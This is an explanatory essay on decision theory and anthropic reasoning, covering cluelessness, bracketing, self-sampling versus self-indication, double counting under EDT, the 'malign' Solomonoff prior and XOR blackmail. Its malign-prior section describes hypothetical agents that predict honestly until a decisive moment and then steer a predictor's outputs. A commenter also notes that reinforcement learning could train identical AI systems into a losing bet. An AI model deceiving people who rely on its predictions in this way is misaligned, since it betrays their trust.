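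Everyday decisions give this view some support. Greaves points out that the conditions for complex cluelessness hold when people choose a career, decide whether to have children or vote on whether to raise taxes for schools. There are good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people use their judgement and decide. She suggests that altruists who feel paralysed may be overstating the importance of the arbitrariness, or that the conditions don't really explain their paralysis. But someone choosing a career can at least look at how similar choices turned out for others, while there is no such record for p.

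Konek reports a more formal challenge from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who assumes that people choose at random among the options their rule permits. Suppose two tickets each pay $1 if it rains, and one costs 45 cents and the other 55 cents. Someone whose credence in rain ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 may buy or refuse either ticket, so she tosses a coin for each, whereas someone with a precise credence of 0.5 buys only the 45-cent ticket.

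| | Average result if it rains | Average result if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each ticket | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Cheaper ticket only | +$0.55 | −$0.45 |

The person with the precise credence does 5 cents better in either case. Pettigrew argues that some precise rule always beats an imprecise one in this way, and that imprecise rules are therefore unreasonable. But the argument depends on the coin tosses. The person with the range is also permitted to buy only the cheaper ticket, and she could adopt that as her policy. Konek concludes that defenders of imprecise credences need to work out systematically how people should choose among permitted options.

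A precise credence makes the altruist's decision easier without giving her any more evidence. If she settles on p = 0.501 and someone else picks 0.499, they reach opposite verdicts, and she could not explain why her number was better. A range has a similar weakness, since she has to choose its ends. If hers ran from 0.501 to 0.53, all three rules would require her to take one box.

### Causal effects in the far future

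If a range is the right response to distant agents, it may also be right for the remote effects of ordinary acts, as Kollin and colleagues think it is. They warn that attempts to improve the far future can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon. There are also possibilities that nobody has thought of, and there is no principled way to decide how much credence to give them.

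Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill argued that no plausible amount of imprecision undermines the case for helping the far future. In their view, no credence in a reasonable set would imply that spending $100 on reducing risks from AI saves only 0.001 lives in expectation. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified.

Someone who raises cluelessness only against acausal arguments therefore has to explain what is different about causal ones. One answer is that people can check some forecasts about wars, epidemics and new technology, but never forecasts about agents they can't observe. Checking might narrow their ranges enough to settle which act is better. But the difference is one of degree, because nobody alive will be able to check forecasts about the next million years either.

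Defenders of ECL add that ignoring distant agents doesn't remove the problem. If EDT is right and the universe is large, buying a bed net is also evidence about what countless other agents do, and some of what they do may be very good or very bad. An altruist has this unknown influence whether or not she thinks about it.

Hedging between decision theories can spread the problem to someone who mostly believes CDT. Suppose they have 1 percent credence in EDT, and p ranges from 0.49 to 0.51. With a million agents, the case for one box ranges from −0.26 to 0.44, always below the 0.99 for both boxes, so the verdict is clearly to take both. With a billion agents, K ranges from −4,000 to +4,000 and the case for one box from about −352 to +352. That range extends both above and below the case for both boxes, so CDT's definite answer no longer settles the choice.

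She would know what to do only if she assumed that she had no acausal influence, but that is no evidence that the assumption is true. If she adopted it for that reason, she could equally ignore anything else that was hard to assess.

### Bracketing

Kollin and colleagues propose "bracketing", in which a person sets aside the effects she is clueless about, without denying that they exist, and bases her choice on the rest. In their example, a donor can give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which is worth 10 to one child, or to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which is worth 1 to another. Future people get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if she gives to Make-A-Wish, and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if she gives to the malaria charity.

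- Make-A-Wish: 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6
- Malaria charity, at 0.3: 10 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 15
- Malaria charity, at 0.8: 10 + 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −60

The totals don't determine which is better. If she sets future people aside, she compares 10 with 1 and gives to the malaria charity.

The simplest version of bracketing considers the people affected one at a time and leaves out everyone for whom the better act is unclear. This can lead to a bad choice. Suppose that act A gives 1 to Ann and 10 to either Ben or Cal, while act B gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cal would get nothing from A. The agent has no idea which of them that is, so she can't tell which act is better for Ben or which is better for Cal. She leaves both out and chooses A for Ann's sake, even though B is certain to do more good, by 20 to 11. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version that looks for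 the largest groups for which one act is clearly better. Ann, Ben and Cal together form such a group, so this version chooses B.

Both versions can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, because each comparison may leave out different people. Someone who followed such a ranking might accept a series of trades certain to leave her worse off. Kollin and colleagues prevent this by having her first rule out any plan that she would have reason to abandon on the basis of total expected value, then use bracketing only to choose among the plans that remain. Kollin and colleagues aren't sure that this is the best solution, since it may not require her to gather information that would end her cluelessness.

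In the million-agent version of Moral Newcomb, the result of bracketing depends on how the altruist divides up the people affected. Suppose she has 10 percent credence in EDT and divides them by place. For any distant place, she can't tell whether the agents there are Good Twins or Evil Twins, so she doesn't know which choice is better for the people near them. She therefore leaves all these places out and takes both boxes, which beats taking one box by 0.90 to 0.88.

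She could also divide people by who affects them. Taking one box is clearly better for the people Good Twins might save, and taking both is clearly better for the people Evil Twins might poison. She is clueless only about the two groups together, so she has no grounds for leaving out one rather than the other, and neither version of bracketing gives her a verdict. This is the partition problem again, applied to people instead of probabilities. Kollin and colleagues think regions of space and time may be more suitable units when someone is deeply uncertain about the far future, because the individuals who will live then are so hard to identify.

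They conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near future over trying to shape the distant one. This doesn't rule out all work on catastrophic risks, since a disaster in the next few decades would kill people alive today. Some cluelessness also exists only because nobody has collected the data. If that is why an altruist doesn't know how an act affects farm animals, she has a reason to find out before she excludes them from her decision.

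DiGiovanni (2025), in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, applies the idea to uncertainty about which normative view is right. If one view can't compare the options, averaging it with the others leaves the options incomparable overall, so he sets that view aside and relies on those that can compare them. In the million-agent example, EDT can't compare taking one box with taking both when p ranges from 0.49 to 0.51, but CDT can. If an altruist treated the two decision theories as such views, she would follow CDT and take both boxes. Leaving out distant places instead can give the opposite answer. At 20 percent credence in EDT, local effects alone favour one box by 1.76 to 0.80.

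## Hypotheses whose probability depends on what we choose

In the earlier cases, an altruist's choice was evidence about what other agents choose. Under some ways of assigning credences, a choice can also be evidence about things that no agent decides, such as whether a deer walks past a cave or whether a star explodes nearby. An altruist who follows EDT would have to count that evidence too.

### Reasoning as a random observer

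Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, describes several cases of this kind. They rely on the self-sampling assumption, under which a person should reason as if she were a random observer from her reference class. For simplicity, Bostrom assumes that this class includes every intelligent observer who ever lives.

He gives two arguments for the assumption. In the first, a hundred prisoners are in separate cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. It seems right for each prisoner to be 90 percent confident that her cell is blue, and if they all bet that way, ninety of them win. The second argument, from cosmology, is that if the universe is large enough, every possible observation occurs somewhere, so every theory of such a universe correctly predicts that somebody will see what astronomers on Earth see. To compare the theories, cosmologists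 have to ask how common that observation would be among observers under each one.

The assumption has strange results for people who can decide how many observers there will be. In "Lazy Adam", Adam and Eve are the only people alive, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The ordinary chance of such a deer is 1 in 10,000. Suppose that with a child, 10 billion people will live in total. If Adam thinks of himself as a random person, his chance of being one of the first two is 1 if nobody else is ever born and 2 in 10 billion otherwise. The odds of a deer against no deer are then

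(0.0001 × 1) : (0.9999 × 2/10,000,000,000), or about 500,000 : 1

Adam should therefore be almost certain that a deer will come, even though his resolution has no effect on deer. To repeat this on ten mornings, he would have to be ready to have about 10⁴⁰ descendants.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that Adam has magical powers. If a real Adam had made the resolution, the deer would have been where they were anyway, and almost certainly none would have come. Adam would have been rational but mistaken to expect one. Bostrom accepts this because any rule for reasoning under uncertainty misleads people in unusual positions, like the ten prisoners in red cells, and the first two humans are in a very unusual position. This defence is less comforting when Adam has to act. EDT uses his own credences, so it recommends making the resolution and waiting for a deer that almost certainly won't come.

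In another of Bostrom's cases, a world government called UN++ expects a series of gamma-ray bursts that would damage human settlements. Each has a 90 percent chance of happening. UN++ resolves that for each burst that happens, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by m. The larger that total, the less likely a random human is to be born as early as the people making this plan. If m is 1,000, their credence in any one burst falls from 90 percent to

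(0.9/1,000) / (0.9/1,000 + 0.1) = 0.9 percent

With ten bursts on the list, their credence that none will happen rises from one in ten billion to about 91 percent. Bostrom says that non-causal decision theories recommend the plan if a burst would be bad enough. Under CDT the plan is misguided, unless a long run of lucky escapes would count as causation. In that case, UN++ must decide without knowing whether it has the power to prevent bursts, and the plan looks good only if UN++ already expects to adopt it.

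These effects depend on humans being the only observers. Suppose 10²⁰ observers live elsewhere and belong to the same reference class. Adam's chance of being Adam is then almost the same whether humanity adds 2 people or 10 billion, so his credence in a deer stays close to 1 in 10,000. Altruists therefore avoid this problem in the large universe that ECL and the Wager rely on.

Observers elsewhere don't remove this effect if the same unknown fact matters everywhere. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a device that will destroy humanity if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and ensure its survival for millions of years if the digit is odd. Under self-sampling, people's early place in history makes it almost certain that the digit is even. If only humans have such a device, observers elsewhere again remove the effect. But if humanity's decision to build one is evidence that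 civilisations everywhere build one, the effect returns. Nearly all observers would then live early in their civilisation's history if the digit is even, and hardly any would if it is odd, so the decision becomes strong evidence of an even digit.

### Favouring hypotheses with more observers

The self-indication assumption removes the effect in Adam's case. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, states it as the rule that an observer should reason as if randomly selected from all the observers who might exist, given what she knows. This multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the number of observers it contains. For Adam, the odds of a deer become

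(0.0001 × 1 × 2) : (0.9999 × 2/10,000,000,000 × 10,000,000,000) = 0.0001 : 0.9999

A world with 10 billion people gives him more chances to exist, which exactly cancels the low probability of being one of the first two. His chance is therefore the ordinary 1 in 10,000. The probability of the bursts in the UN++ case returns to 90 percent in the same way. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* defends the rule by arguing that possible observers deserve the same treatment as actual ones. In simple cases the rule also cancels the leverage penalty, since a world with N people whose fates depend on someone gets about N times the weight.

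Bostrom thinks the consequences are unacceptable. Suppose two theories of physics are equally well supported, but the second implies a trillion times as many observers as the first. When physicists prepare an experiment to decide between them, a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. Even if the experiment favoured the first theory by a million to one, he would still think the second a million times more likely.

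An altruist who uses self-indication makes the same inference when she considers ECL. If a theory implies that a million times as many agents are in her position, she gives it a million times the weight, so she becomes nearly certain that the universe is very large. She then needs little cosmological evidence for ECL's first premise, but anyone who finds the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning absurd should distrust this argument too. Armstrong adds that self-indication fails if the expected number of observers is infinite, and that both assumptions fail if the actual number is infinite.

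Self-sampling has its own drawback, because its answers depend on who belongs in the reference class. Bostrom suggests that a narrower class might avoid the strange results about Adam, but he leaves open whether a rule restricted in this way could still do what cosmologists need.

The standard test case for the two assumptions is the Sleeping Beauty problem mentioned earlier, in which Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails. When she wakes, self-sampling gives heads a credence of 1/2 and self-indication gives it 1/3. Philosophers who defend these answers are called halfers and thirders, and they still disagree. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty also dreams. While dreaming, she gives heads a credence of 1/2, but when she wakes and takes account of having been woken that day, her credence falls below 1/2. Ackermans claims to show this using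 only principles that halfers who follow David Lewis accept.

### Deciding whether to run simulations

In his simulation argument, Bostrom also reasons that if advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, and the simulated people are conscious, then most people with experiences like ours are simulated. This raises a further question for EDT, because humanity may one day have to decide whether to run such simulations.

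Suppose that each civilisation that runs them creates 99 simulated populations as large as its own. If a share f of civilisations like ours do so, and we ignore simulations inside simulations, the share of such populations that are simulated is

99f / (1 + 99f)

| Share of civilisations that run simulations | Credence that we are simulated |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 20% | 95% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
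| 0% | 0% |

Deciding to run simulations can't cause humanity to have been simulated all along, so CDT ignores this connection. Under EDT, the decision is evidence that f is high. How much this matters depends on the initial estimate of f. If the decision raises an altruist's estimate from 20 to 50 percent, her credence that she is simulated rises by only three percentage points. If it raises her estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, her credence rises by about 41 points. A decision not to run simulations would therefore be reassuring only if it were evidence that almost nobody runs them.

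The way humanity treats simulated people might also be evidence about how any simulators treat us. If an altruist decides to treat simulated people well, she has some reason to think that anyone simulating her made the same decision. But simulators would have technology and knowledge that people today lack, so their decisions might be only weakly correlated with hers.

Unlike in Adam's case, self-indication doesn't remove the effect here. Only one Adam exists whether or not the deer comes, but if all civilisations run simulations, there are a hundred times as many populations in our position as there would otherwise be. Someone who uses self-indication therefore starts out more confident that simulations are common.

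### Counting the same people twice

EDT and self-indication both respond to the number of people in a chooser's position. Using them together can count those people twice.

Suppose that a fair coin creates one person if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. Nobody created this way knows how the coin landed. Each may accept a bet that loses a on heads and wins b per person on tails. They reason identically, so either all accept or all refuse, and each cares about the total winnings. Before the toss, a policy of accepting has an expected value of

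½ × (−a) + ½ × 2b

which is positive if 2b is greater than a. Now suppose that one of these people uses self-indication, which gives tails a credence of 2/3, and follows EDT. She calculates

⅓ × (−a) + ⅔ × 2b

which is positive if 4b is greater than a. If a is 3 and b is 1, she accepts the bet, although a policy of accepting loses half a unit on average. The second person on tails entered her calculation once when she raised her credence in tails and again when she added up the winnings.

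The error grows with the number of people. If tails creates n people, the policy is worthwhile before the toss when nb exceeds a, but she accepts whenever n²b exceeds a. An altruist who used self-indication to become confident that the universe is large, and then multiplied the stakes by the number of correlated agents in it, would make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

The four combinations of decision theory and credence accept the bet under these conditions:

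| | Tails has credence 1/2 | Tails has credence 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | b > a | 2b > a |
| EDT | 2b > a | 4b > a |

Two of the combinations of decision theory and credence match the policy that looks best before the toss. A follower of CDT counts only her own winnings, so she needs the higher credence in tails to make up for ignoring the second person. A follower of EDT already counts both people's winnings, so she should keep her credence in tails at 1/2.

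The philosopher R. A. Briggs reached a similar conclusion about Sleeping Beauty: followers of CDT should be thirders and followers of EDT should be halfers. Under certain assumptions, Briggs shows that these pairings are safe from a Dutch book and that the other two are not. An evidentialist thirder, for example, faces these bets:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +$15 | −$15 |
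| Bet on each waking | −$20 | +$5 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

The first bet breaks even at a credence of 1/2. On waking, Beauty expects that if she accepts the second bet now, she also accepts it on any other waking, so she values accepting at ⅓ × (−$20) + ⅔ × $10 = $0. With a tiny bonus, she accepts both bets and loses $5 whether the coin landed heads or tails.

Other results make it doubtful that betting can settle the dispute. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) reports a more complicated game, due to Shaw, in which the thirder is supposed to choose wrongly under either decision theory. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* changes the experiment so that followers of EDT lose money whether they are halfers or thirders. Becoming a halfer therefore does not necessarily solve the problem for them.

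### Why ordinary evidence causes the same problem

A case from LessWrong shows that double counting can occur without a coin that changes how many people exist. In *EDT with updating double counts*, N copies of an altruist in a very large universe each consider a mathematical statement that they think has a 50 percent chance of being true. Each checks it with a calculator that gives the wrong answer at random 1 percent of the time. One copy gets the answer "true" and is offered a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true and costs $1,000 if it is false. At 99 percent confidence, this is a bad bet.

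EDT can recommend it anyway. If the statement is true, 0.99N copies have seen the same answer and win with her. If it is false, only 0.01N have seen that answer and lose with her. Having raised her credence to 0.99, she calculates

0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 = about +$0.88N

She has used the calculator's answer twice, first to form her credence and then to work out how many copies are betting. With her original credence of 1/2, the policy of accepting after that answer is worth

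0.5 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × $1,000 = about −$4.50N

The post argues that a follower of EDT should use the second calculation. She still responds to the calculator, because her policy is to bet only after certain answers, but she does so by counting the copies who see each answer. What people ordinarily call updating is then part of the expected value calculation, so she shouldn't also update beforehand.

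A commenter on the post goes further, citing the modified Sleeping Beauty experiment to argue that EDT shouldn't be combined with any updating on empirical evidence. The commenter also notes that in a large enough universe, observers of every kind exist whichever hypothesis is true. An agent who rejects only worlds that contain nobody with her observations would therefore reject none, and would in effect be updateless. The commenter is less sure what happens when an agent learns a mathematical fact rather than an empirical one. This uncertainty matters for ECL because a link between two reasoners can disappear once one of them works out such a fact.

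Another commenter points out that reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding its choices, could teach many identical systems to accept the losing bet. A winning round rewards 99 percent of the systems for taking the bet, while a losing round punishes only 1 percent. This assumes that each system's reward is based on the group's total winnings.

### Deciding without self-locating credences

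Armstrong proposes looking for the right decision directly, without using the disputed credences. His anthropic decision theory uses only the ordinary probabilities of each world, as an outsider would judge them, along with the agent's values and how the copies' decisions are linked. He describes it as an application of updateless decision theory and FDT to such problems.

He offers Beauty, on each waking, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she cares about the total winnings. A policy of paying x is worth

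½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she should pay up to £2/3, as if she were a thirder. If she cares about the average winnings per waking, the policy is worth ½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x, and she should pay up to 50p, as if she were a halfer. Her bets therefore don't reveal what she believes about the coin unless we know what she values. Armstrong also mentions a variant in which the two people on tails have opposite aims. Their winnings then cancel, as with a Good Twin and an Evil Twin, and only the loss on heads is left, so neither should pay anything.

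The same method explains the presumptuous philosopher. If he cares about everyone's total winnings, he may accept very long odds on the larger universe, because vast numbers of philosophers win the same bet if he is right. Armstrong considers this no stranger than any other decision based on a tiny probability and a huge payoff. A selfish philosopher wins only once in either universe, so he bets at even odds.

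Armstrong leaves UN++ for a later paper, but the method also applies to it. From the outside, each burst has a 90 percent chance of happening whatever UN++ decides, so the plan doesn't prevent any bursts. Someone who cares about average welfare might still like the plan because of an odd feature of averaging. If a burst does a fixed amount of damage and the colonies make the population 1,000 times larger, the damage per person is 1,000 times smaller.

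This approach also changes an earlier result about the Wager. In the million-agent example, the altruist got an expected K of 4 by treating herself as a random draw from the agents. If she instead uses the odds from before that step and still counts every correlated agent, the expected K is zero. She can still argue from evolution that her values are common, but she can't use her own existence as further evidence.

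Armstrong's theory is best justified when the agents are identical. For other agents, he relies on "self-confirming linkings", which are claims about how two agents' decisions are related that come true if both agents believe them. There may be several such claims, and they can divide the gains differently. Armstrong assumes there is a fair way to choose among them but doesn't give one, so his theory has the same bargaining problem as ECL.

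### Agents who try to influence a prior

All these methods start from the probabilities of different worlds before anyone considers her own place in them. The Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, is one proposal for assigning those probabilities. It gives weight to every computer program that could have produced the data, and halves that weight for each extra bit of program length. This seems to give an altruist a general rule that favours simple hypotheses, which she lacked when she tried to divide her credence equally among possible agents.

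*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops an objection that it credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The objection runs as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes, because simple laws can have complicated results. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few rules, is an example.
2. Some of those universes contain agents with goals.
3. Some of the agents work out that people elsewhere use the prior to make important decisions, and want to influence those decisions.
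4. They write out the data those people have seen, followed by predictions that suit their own goals, in some easily specified part of their universe.
5. A program that simulates their universe and reads that part is then a hypothesis in the prior, and it fits all the data so far.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives the example of people who feed sensor data to such a prior and ask it to predict what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. Suppose the program that describes our universe and locates the sensor in it takes 500 bits. If the agents' program takes 480, it gets 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much weight, so the agents almost entirely determine the prediction.

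The agents' program might be shorter than the honest one, which has to pick out the sensor from everything else in the universe. The agents can concentrate on sensors that feed important decisions. Their motive depends on what people choose, since nobody would try to influence a prior that was never used for anything important. If people decided to rely on the prior, they would give the agents a reason to make it unreliable, even though nothing people do has a causal effect on those agents.

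Even if the agents can mislead people only a limited number of times, one error may be enough, because they can predict honestly until a decision that matters greatly to them. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), when the prior predicts a sequence that some program generates without randomness, the number of errors is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest such program, because each error discredits every program that made it. If people always choose the prediction with more weight behind it, each error removes at least half of the remaining weight, so a true program with a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ is outweighed at most about 500 times.

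Critics also doubt that the agents' program would be shorter. That program has to specify their universe, the place they write to and, indirectly, which predictions are important. Nobody can write these programs out and compare them. Their lengths also depend on the programming language. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters over a long series of predictions, but in the example a difference of 20 bits decides who controls the answer.

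Another objection is that the simulated agents would have to understand a calculation that includes them and every other program. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?*, the objector says that the argument requires a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and that needed to understand it well enough to influence it. One reply is that such gaps are common, because the same problem usually has both slow and fast solutions. The agents might be able to predict the calculation's result roughly without running all of it.

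No computer can calculate the exact prior, so any real user would have to approximate it. An approximation that considered only programs too small or too short-running to simulate a civilisation would contain no such agents, but an altruist also couldn't use it to form credences about distant civilisations.

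## Where the debate between the decision theories stands

ECL works only if some acausal theory is right, and the Wager works only if an altruist gives such a theory at least a little credence. Most decision theorists reject EDT's answer to Newcomb's problem, but a minority accept it. Recent papers have strengthened some objections to EDT, and others have identified serious problems with CDT.

### What philosophers think

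The best evidence of professional philosophers' opinions comes from the PhilPapers surveys. In 2009, 31 percent of 931 respondents accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and 21 percent towards taking one. The remaining 47 percent gave other answers, and about half of them said they didn't know the issue well enough to answer.

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a second survey, from 2020, which asked around 2,000 philosophers 100 questions. One was "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?", as listed in PhilPeople's *Survey questions*. A breakdown of the answers, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, excludes everyone who skipped the question or didn't know the issue well enough. The first 2009 row below includes those people, and the second does not.

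| Group | Number | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, everyone | 931 | 21% | 31% |
| 2009, counted as in 2020 | 668 | 30% | 44% |
| 2020, departments like those of 2009 | 470 | 28% | 43% |
| 2020, everyone | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| 2020, decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |

On a like-for-like count, opinion hardly moved in eleven years, although one-boxing appears to have gained ten points. The public, by contrast, may favor one-boxing. In 1974 *Scientific American* asked its readers for their choices, and 74 percent of the 652 who replied took one box, but people who write to a magazine about a puzzle are not a random sample.

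If a fifth of the specialists take one box, it is hard to justify giving every acausal theory a credence of zero, and the Wager may need a credence of only a fraction of 1 percent. However, these figures don't measure support for EDT, since followers of FDT also take one box, and they don't show what anyone thinks about distant agents.

### Whether one-boxers' wealth counts in their favour

The best-known argument for EDT is called "Why ain'cha rich?", a question put to two-boxers. In their version, the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price argue that one-boxers make more on average and everyone can see this in advance, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

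Causal decision theorists reply that this compares people in different situations. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, explain that two-boxers leave with more than one-boxers both among people who find the opaque box full and among people who find it empty. One-boxers are richer overall only because their opaque box is usually full.

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, gives a different reply, which is that in some cases the followers of EDT are the ones who foreseeably end up poorer. In his game, a player sees how a fair coin landed and then says "Up" or "Down". A demon hears her and guesses how the coin landed. The demon hasn't seen the coin, but it has predicted almost perfectly what she would say on heads and what she would say on tails. If her answer surprises it or gives it no information, it guesses at random. She receives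 these amounts:

| Coin | Her answer | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, she should obviously say "Up", and the demon knows she will. On tails, her expected payoff depends on what the demon predicted she would say on tails.

| | It predicted "Up" | It predicted "Down" |
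|---|---|---|
| She says "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| She says "Down" | 22 | 44 |

The prediction is nearly always right, so EDT compares 34 with 44 and recommends "Down". But a player who says "Up" on heads and "Down" on tails tells the demon how the coin landed, so she gets 40 or 44, an average of 42. A version of CDT by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow compares the sums of the rows, 74 and 66, and recommends "Up". The demon then learns nothing from her answer and guesses at random, so she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

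The philosopher Ian Wells had already published a case in which followers of EDT do worse. Ahmed objected that the case was unfair because the two players began with different beliefs about what they would do later. Weatherson avoids this objection because a follower of EDT and a follower of Gallow's theory have the same beliefs when they see tails.

CDT is now a family of theories, however, and some of them agree with EDT about the second table, so their followers also average 42. The ranking also depends on the payoff of 400. If it were below 60, EDT would come out ahead, even though that payoff doesn't affect what to do on tails, the only point where EDT and Gallow's theory differ. Weatherson therefore concludes only that evidentialists can't consistently appeal to wealth, and he does not claim to have refuted EDT.

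He leaves open whether theories that evaluate whole strategies can use the argument. An agent who chose her strategy before the toss would say "Up" both times and average 127, and she would also take one box in Newcomb's problem. If wealth is evidence for any approach, it seems to favour choosing policies in advance over EDT.

### Smoking and the tickle defence

A second complaint about EDT is that it recommends acts that are good news but do no good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cooperating with a psychological twin as "auspicious but not efficacious". The usual example is the smoking lesion, or in some versions a smoking gene. Mohajeri (2023), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, works through the case with figures from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. A long life is worth 10 and the pleasure of smoking 1, and 60 percent of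 smokers get cancer, compared with 20 percent of non-smokers. Under plain EDT, the expected values are

- Smoke: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5
- Do not smoke: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8

Plain EDT therefore recommends not smoking, even though the gene causes all the extra cancer and giving up smoking prevents none of it.

The reply mentioned earlier, that someone who already knows she wants to smoke learns nothing more from smoking, comes from the philosopher Ellery Eells. It is now called the tickle defence, where the "tickle" is the urge that the gene produces and that a person can notice before she chooses. If c is her chance of cancer given what she has noticed, smoking is worth 11 − 10c and not smoking is worth 10 − 10c, so EDT now recommends smoking.

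Eells thought that the defence also removes the evidential reason to take one box, because the predictor responded to the beliefs and desires behind the choice. If he is right, it could remove the reason to cooperate with distant agents as well. An evidentialist who wants to keep ECL therefore needs to treat genes and twins differently. She might say that a gene contributes only an urge, whereas a twin goes through the whole deliberation, so only the final choice reveals what the twin will do. This is plausible for exact copies but much less so for aliens.

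In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) argues that evidentialists can't always use the tickle defence to imitate causal reasoning. Suppose your computer mostly works and you know nothing about repairing it. Leaving it alone won't change the chance that it works, and tinkering will lower that chance, so you should leave it alone.

EDT can't accept both of those premises. If you have a credence in each act, your overall credence that the computer will work is an average of your credences given each act. So if tinkering lowers that credence, leaving the computer alone must raise it. EDT can still recommend leaving the computer alone, since 0.9 is better than 0.5 whatever the average is. Vassend objects that EDT reaches the right answer without capturing the reason for it. This objection matters to a theory of causal reasoning but does little to settle whether distant agents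 count.

### Paying for better news

Isaacs and Levinstein think Newcomb's problem is a poor test of whether EDT manages the news, because FDT also recommends taking one box and can't be accused of managing the news. They propose a case in which the tickle defence doesn't help.

John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. While he waits, a light flashes in each of two rounds. On tails, each flash is red with probability 0.9 and otherwise green, and on heads the probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later flash red. The captors erase his memory after the first round. John now sees red, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

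If John doesn't pay, the expected number of red flashes is 1.8 on tails and 0.2 on heads, so his credence in tails is 1.8/2 = 0.9. If he pays, a red flash in the first round guarantees another in the second, and the expected numbers become 1.89 and 0.29. His credence in tails is then 1.89/2.18, or about 0.867. Paying adds false alarms, which make each red flash weaker evidence of tails. EDT therefore recommends paying, although the captors torture payers exactly as often as non-payers.

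Some philosophers would instead say that John learns from a red flash only that he sees red at least once, so his credence in tails is about 0.84 whether or not he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein answer this objection by adding a second coin toss, which decides which round's light is bright and which is dim. No two flashes then look the same, and the major views about such situations all give credences of 0.9 and 0.867.

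A follower of EDT could add a ratifiability requirement, under which an act has to look best even if she supposes she has already decided to do it. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this would plausibly change the verdict, but they distrust the requirement because it sometimes rules out every option. She could also choose a policy before seeing any lights. The chance of torture is then one half under either policy, and a policy of paying costs $1.09 on average, so she refuses to pay. Choosing a policy in advance also prevented double counting in the last section.

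The objection also has less force against an altruist in a large universe. Suppose a million prisoners face this choice, each with a separate coin, and all decide alike. John's decision to pay is good news only about his own coin, but it means the prisoners together lose about $1.09 million. If he cared about everyone equally, EDT would recommend paying only if he valued preventing one case of torture at more than about $33 million, and this figure would rise with the number of prisoners.

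### XOR blackmail

Isaacs and Levinstein see further support for their charge in XOR blackmail, a case that Soares and Fallenstein published in 2015. In the usual version, a homeowner has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and extremely accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and considers sending her a letter that asks for $1,000. It sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

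- She has no termites, and she will pay.
- She has termites, and she will not pay.

In logic, "XOR" means "one or the other but not both". She receives the letter, in which the predictor explains the rule.

Paying would imply that she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing would imply that she has termites and loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying does not affect whether she has termites. Suppose the chance of termites is 1 percent before any letter arrives.

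| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who would pay | Gets the letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Someone who would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Gets the letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Being the kind of person who pays changes when she gets a letter and has no effect on how often she has termites.

A defender of EDT could accept the verdict. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay have sound houses and those who refuse have ruined ones, so she would rather be among the payers. But this is the argument from wealth again, and it counts only people who get letters. Among everyone who might get one, those who would pay do worse than those who would refuse.

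She could also try the tickle defence. If the predictor judges her by her character, and she knows her character, she can already infer from the letter whether she has termites. She has them if she is the refusing type and doesn't if she is the paying type. Paying is a waste in both cases, so EDT recommends keeping the $1,000. This defence fails if the predictor foresees the act itself, because paying is then conclusive evidence that she has no termites, whatever she believed about her character.

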